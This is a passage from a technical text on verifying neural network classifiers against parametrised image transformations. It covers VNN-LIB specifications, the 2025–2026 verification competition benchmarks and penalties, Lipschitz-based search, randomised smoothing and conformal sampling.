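To verify a parametrised set with a standard tool, a user typically prepares two files. The ONNX network file contains the transformation layers followed by the classifier. The VNN-LIB specification file contains the box of parameters and the output condition.

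The three-pixel image from the discussion of brightness and contrast needs two inputs and one output. Its specification in VNN-LIB 1.0 is:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)   ; contrast
(declare-const X_1 Real)   ; brightness
(declare-const Y_0 Real)   ; score
(assert (>= X_0 0.8))
(assert (<= X_0 1.2))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.1))
(assert (<= X_1 0.1))
(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))
```

The file describes a counterexample, so its last line requires a score of zero or less, the opposite of the property. "Unsat" means that no such input exists and the property holds. "Sat" comes with a counterexample, here a contrast and a brightness. The correct answer is "unsat" for the network without clipped pixel values. With the clipping layer it is "sat", and one counterexample is a contrast of 1.2 and a brightness of 0.1.

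Sometimes the output condition depends on the inputs. One competition benchmark compares a controller's output with a linear function of the aircraft's state. The older VNN-LIB format couldn't express this comparison, so the benchmark's designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, where the specification can refer to them.

Rotation is harder to write as a network. α,β-CROWN supports sines and cosines, but for a 28 × 28 pixel digit the full interpolation formula has 614,656 terms, one for each pair of source and output pixels. Ordinary image software looks up only the four nearest pixels, but a verifier that did the same would have to handle a lookup whose position depends on the angle. Super-DeepG's linear bounds avoid this problem.

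Mistakes in the added layers can lead to a valid proof about the wrong images. A useful check before verification is to run the joined network on a few parameter values and compare its images with those from the original software.

### Low-dimensional problems in the competition

Eight teams submitted tools to the 2025 verification competition, which had 25 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had just added Clip-and-Verify. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The table shows five of the 2026 benchmarks, in which the inputs are a few parameters or latent codes, or the images come from camera motion. The time limit is each benchmark's total time budget divided by its number of problems.

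| Benchmark | Inputs | Network parameters | Mean time limit | Best result: proved / refuted / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated road images (cGAN) | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 17 min | 8 / 12 / 1 |
| Generated taxiway images (LinearizeNN) | 4 | 203,000 | 15 min | 59 / 1 / 0 |
| Traffic-sign detection (CCTSDB-YOLO) | 2 | 100,000 | 6 min | 11 / 28 / 0 |
| Distribution shift | 792 | 342,000 to 855,000 | 5 min | 64 / 8 / 0 |
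| Camera motion (MetaRoom) | 5,376 | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 3.5 min | 93 / 6 / 1 |

The cGAN networks turn a distance and four latent numbers into a picture of a vehicle ahead, then estimate the distance from that picture. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the input distance. The fastest tools found most counterexamples in a second or two, while proofs took them from a few seconds to about two minutes. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each solved 20 of the 21 problems, but each problem lets the five inputs vary only over small ranges.

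LinearizeNN uses the taxiway generator from Katz, Corso and colleagues. Its inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two latent numbers. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. The proofs show that the controller's output stays close to a linear approximation in each region, but not that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

The results also show how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a baseline tool without branch and bound, searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds over the whole box. It proved only 14 of the 59 true properties on LinearizeNN.

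The distribution-shift benchmark uses a generative model that shears handwritten digits. Of its 792 inputs, 784 are the pixels of the original digit. The benchmark's description keeps these fixed, so only eight latent numbers can vary. Six tools solved all 72 problems. SuperSimple did much better here, proving 53 of the 64 true properties, so most of these sets needed no splitting.

MetaRoom's inputs come from a low-dimensional change, in which a camera moves along one axis or turns about another. The verifier receives only the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, which gives 5,376 pixel ranges. It therefore can't split the camera's position, and it may return a counterexample that no camera position produces.

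The camera movements are tiny, for example at most 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees in either direction. Covering one centimetre in either direction would take 1,000 boxes of that size. The high success rate therefore doesn't show that current tools can verify ordinary camera movements in this form.

### When the tools disagree

The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. If two tools give different answers, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. The organisers gave 40 penalties on the five benchmarks in the table, 31 of them to Agate, a new tool with a bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

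The other nine penalties are more informative. On the distribution-shift benchmark, a tool called ACT found one of the eight counterexamples and received penalties on seven problems, which suggests that it reported seven false properties as proved. The remaining two penalties, on cGAN, went to SobolBox, which samples the inputs and then searches near the extreme outputs. It reports that a property holds if it finds no violation, and its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". In the regular track, it gave 204 such answers that no counterexample contradicted. The two penalties seem to be for properties that it wrongly reported as true.

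A false proof goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. On a vision transformer benchmark whose input regions are norm balls, ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while the next best tool proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with easily found counterexamples, so the results can't show whether the additional 77 proofs are correct. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions could require tools to supply proofs that others can check.

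### Searching with a Lipschitz constant

Some methods accept a weaker guarantee to handle larger networks. GeoRobust (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) searches the parameter range by running the classifier on transformed images. It doesn't need the network's weights, so it works with large ImageNet classifiers.

The guarantee depends on a Lipschitz constant K, as in a sampling proof along a curve, here for the classifier's margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest other score). The search repeatedly splits the parts with the weakest bounds, as DeepG does.

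Suppose the rotation ranges from −20 to 20 degrees, the margin is 1 at every tested angle, and K is 0.5 per degree. Each part must then have a radius below 2 degrees, so 11 runs of the network are enough. If the margin can actually change by 5 per degree, it could fall below zero and recover between two tested angles, so the 11 runs would not verify the full range.

A constant estimated from samples can be too low for the same reason, so a method that uses one is a systematic search for failures rather than a proof. Computing a guaranteed constant requires access to the weights, and the hardness results apply to that problem too. Each extra parameter also multiplies the number of parts, as it does in input splitting.

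### Smoothing over the parameters

Randomised smoothing proves a property of a smoothed classifier rather than of the original network. The smoothed classifier applies the transformation to the input many times with random parameters, runs the original network on each result and returns the most common label.

For a brightness shift, suppose the random shifts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the original network returns the same label with probability at least p, where p is above ½, the smoothed classifier keeps that label for every additional shift smaller than

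σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed range is about 0.128 in either direction. This assumes that pixel values aren't clipped, so that two successive shifts simply add up.

The probability p has to be estimated from samples, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. If all 1,000 samples receive the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the range is about 0.25. With 100,000 samples that all receive the same label, the range is only about 0.38. The smoothed classifier also needs many network runs for every prediction after deployment, and it can be less accurate than the original.

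Rotation doesn't fit this formula exactly, because rotating an image twice also interpolates it twice. Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS, 2021) therefore bounds the interpolation error between sampled angles and adds random noise to the pixels. It has produced guarantees for ImageNet classifiers, which are much larger than the classifiers that complete or bound-based verifiers have verified against rotation. GSmooth (2022) represents complicated transformations with a learned image-to-image network, so its guarantee also depends on how accurately that network reproduces the transformation.

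In 2022, Hu, Liu and colleagues applied smoothing to camera motion and described the MetaRoom dataset. With a detailed point cloud of each room, they could generate the view from any nearby camera position, so the random parameter can be the position itself. The competition version instead replaces the position with thousands of pixel ranges.

### Sampling the outputs

Sampling can also estimate which outputs a network produces, without smoothing it. NNV does this with conformal prediction for networks and inputs too large for its star sets. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues developed the approach in 2025 for semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image.

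A simple version runs the network on random inputs from the specification and scores each output by its distance from a predicted output. With 999 samples, the next random sample's score will be no greater than the 990th smallest score with probability at least 99%. The set of all outputs with scores up to that limit is a probabilistic estimate of the reachable set. This works for any architecture, and the number of samples doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

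However, the guarantee is about a randomly chosen input, so it allows some inputs to violate the property. For example, if the wrong advisory in an ACAS Xu network occupied 0.1% of a path, 1,000 random samples would miss it about 37% of the time, while ExactLine would find it every time, barring rounding error.
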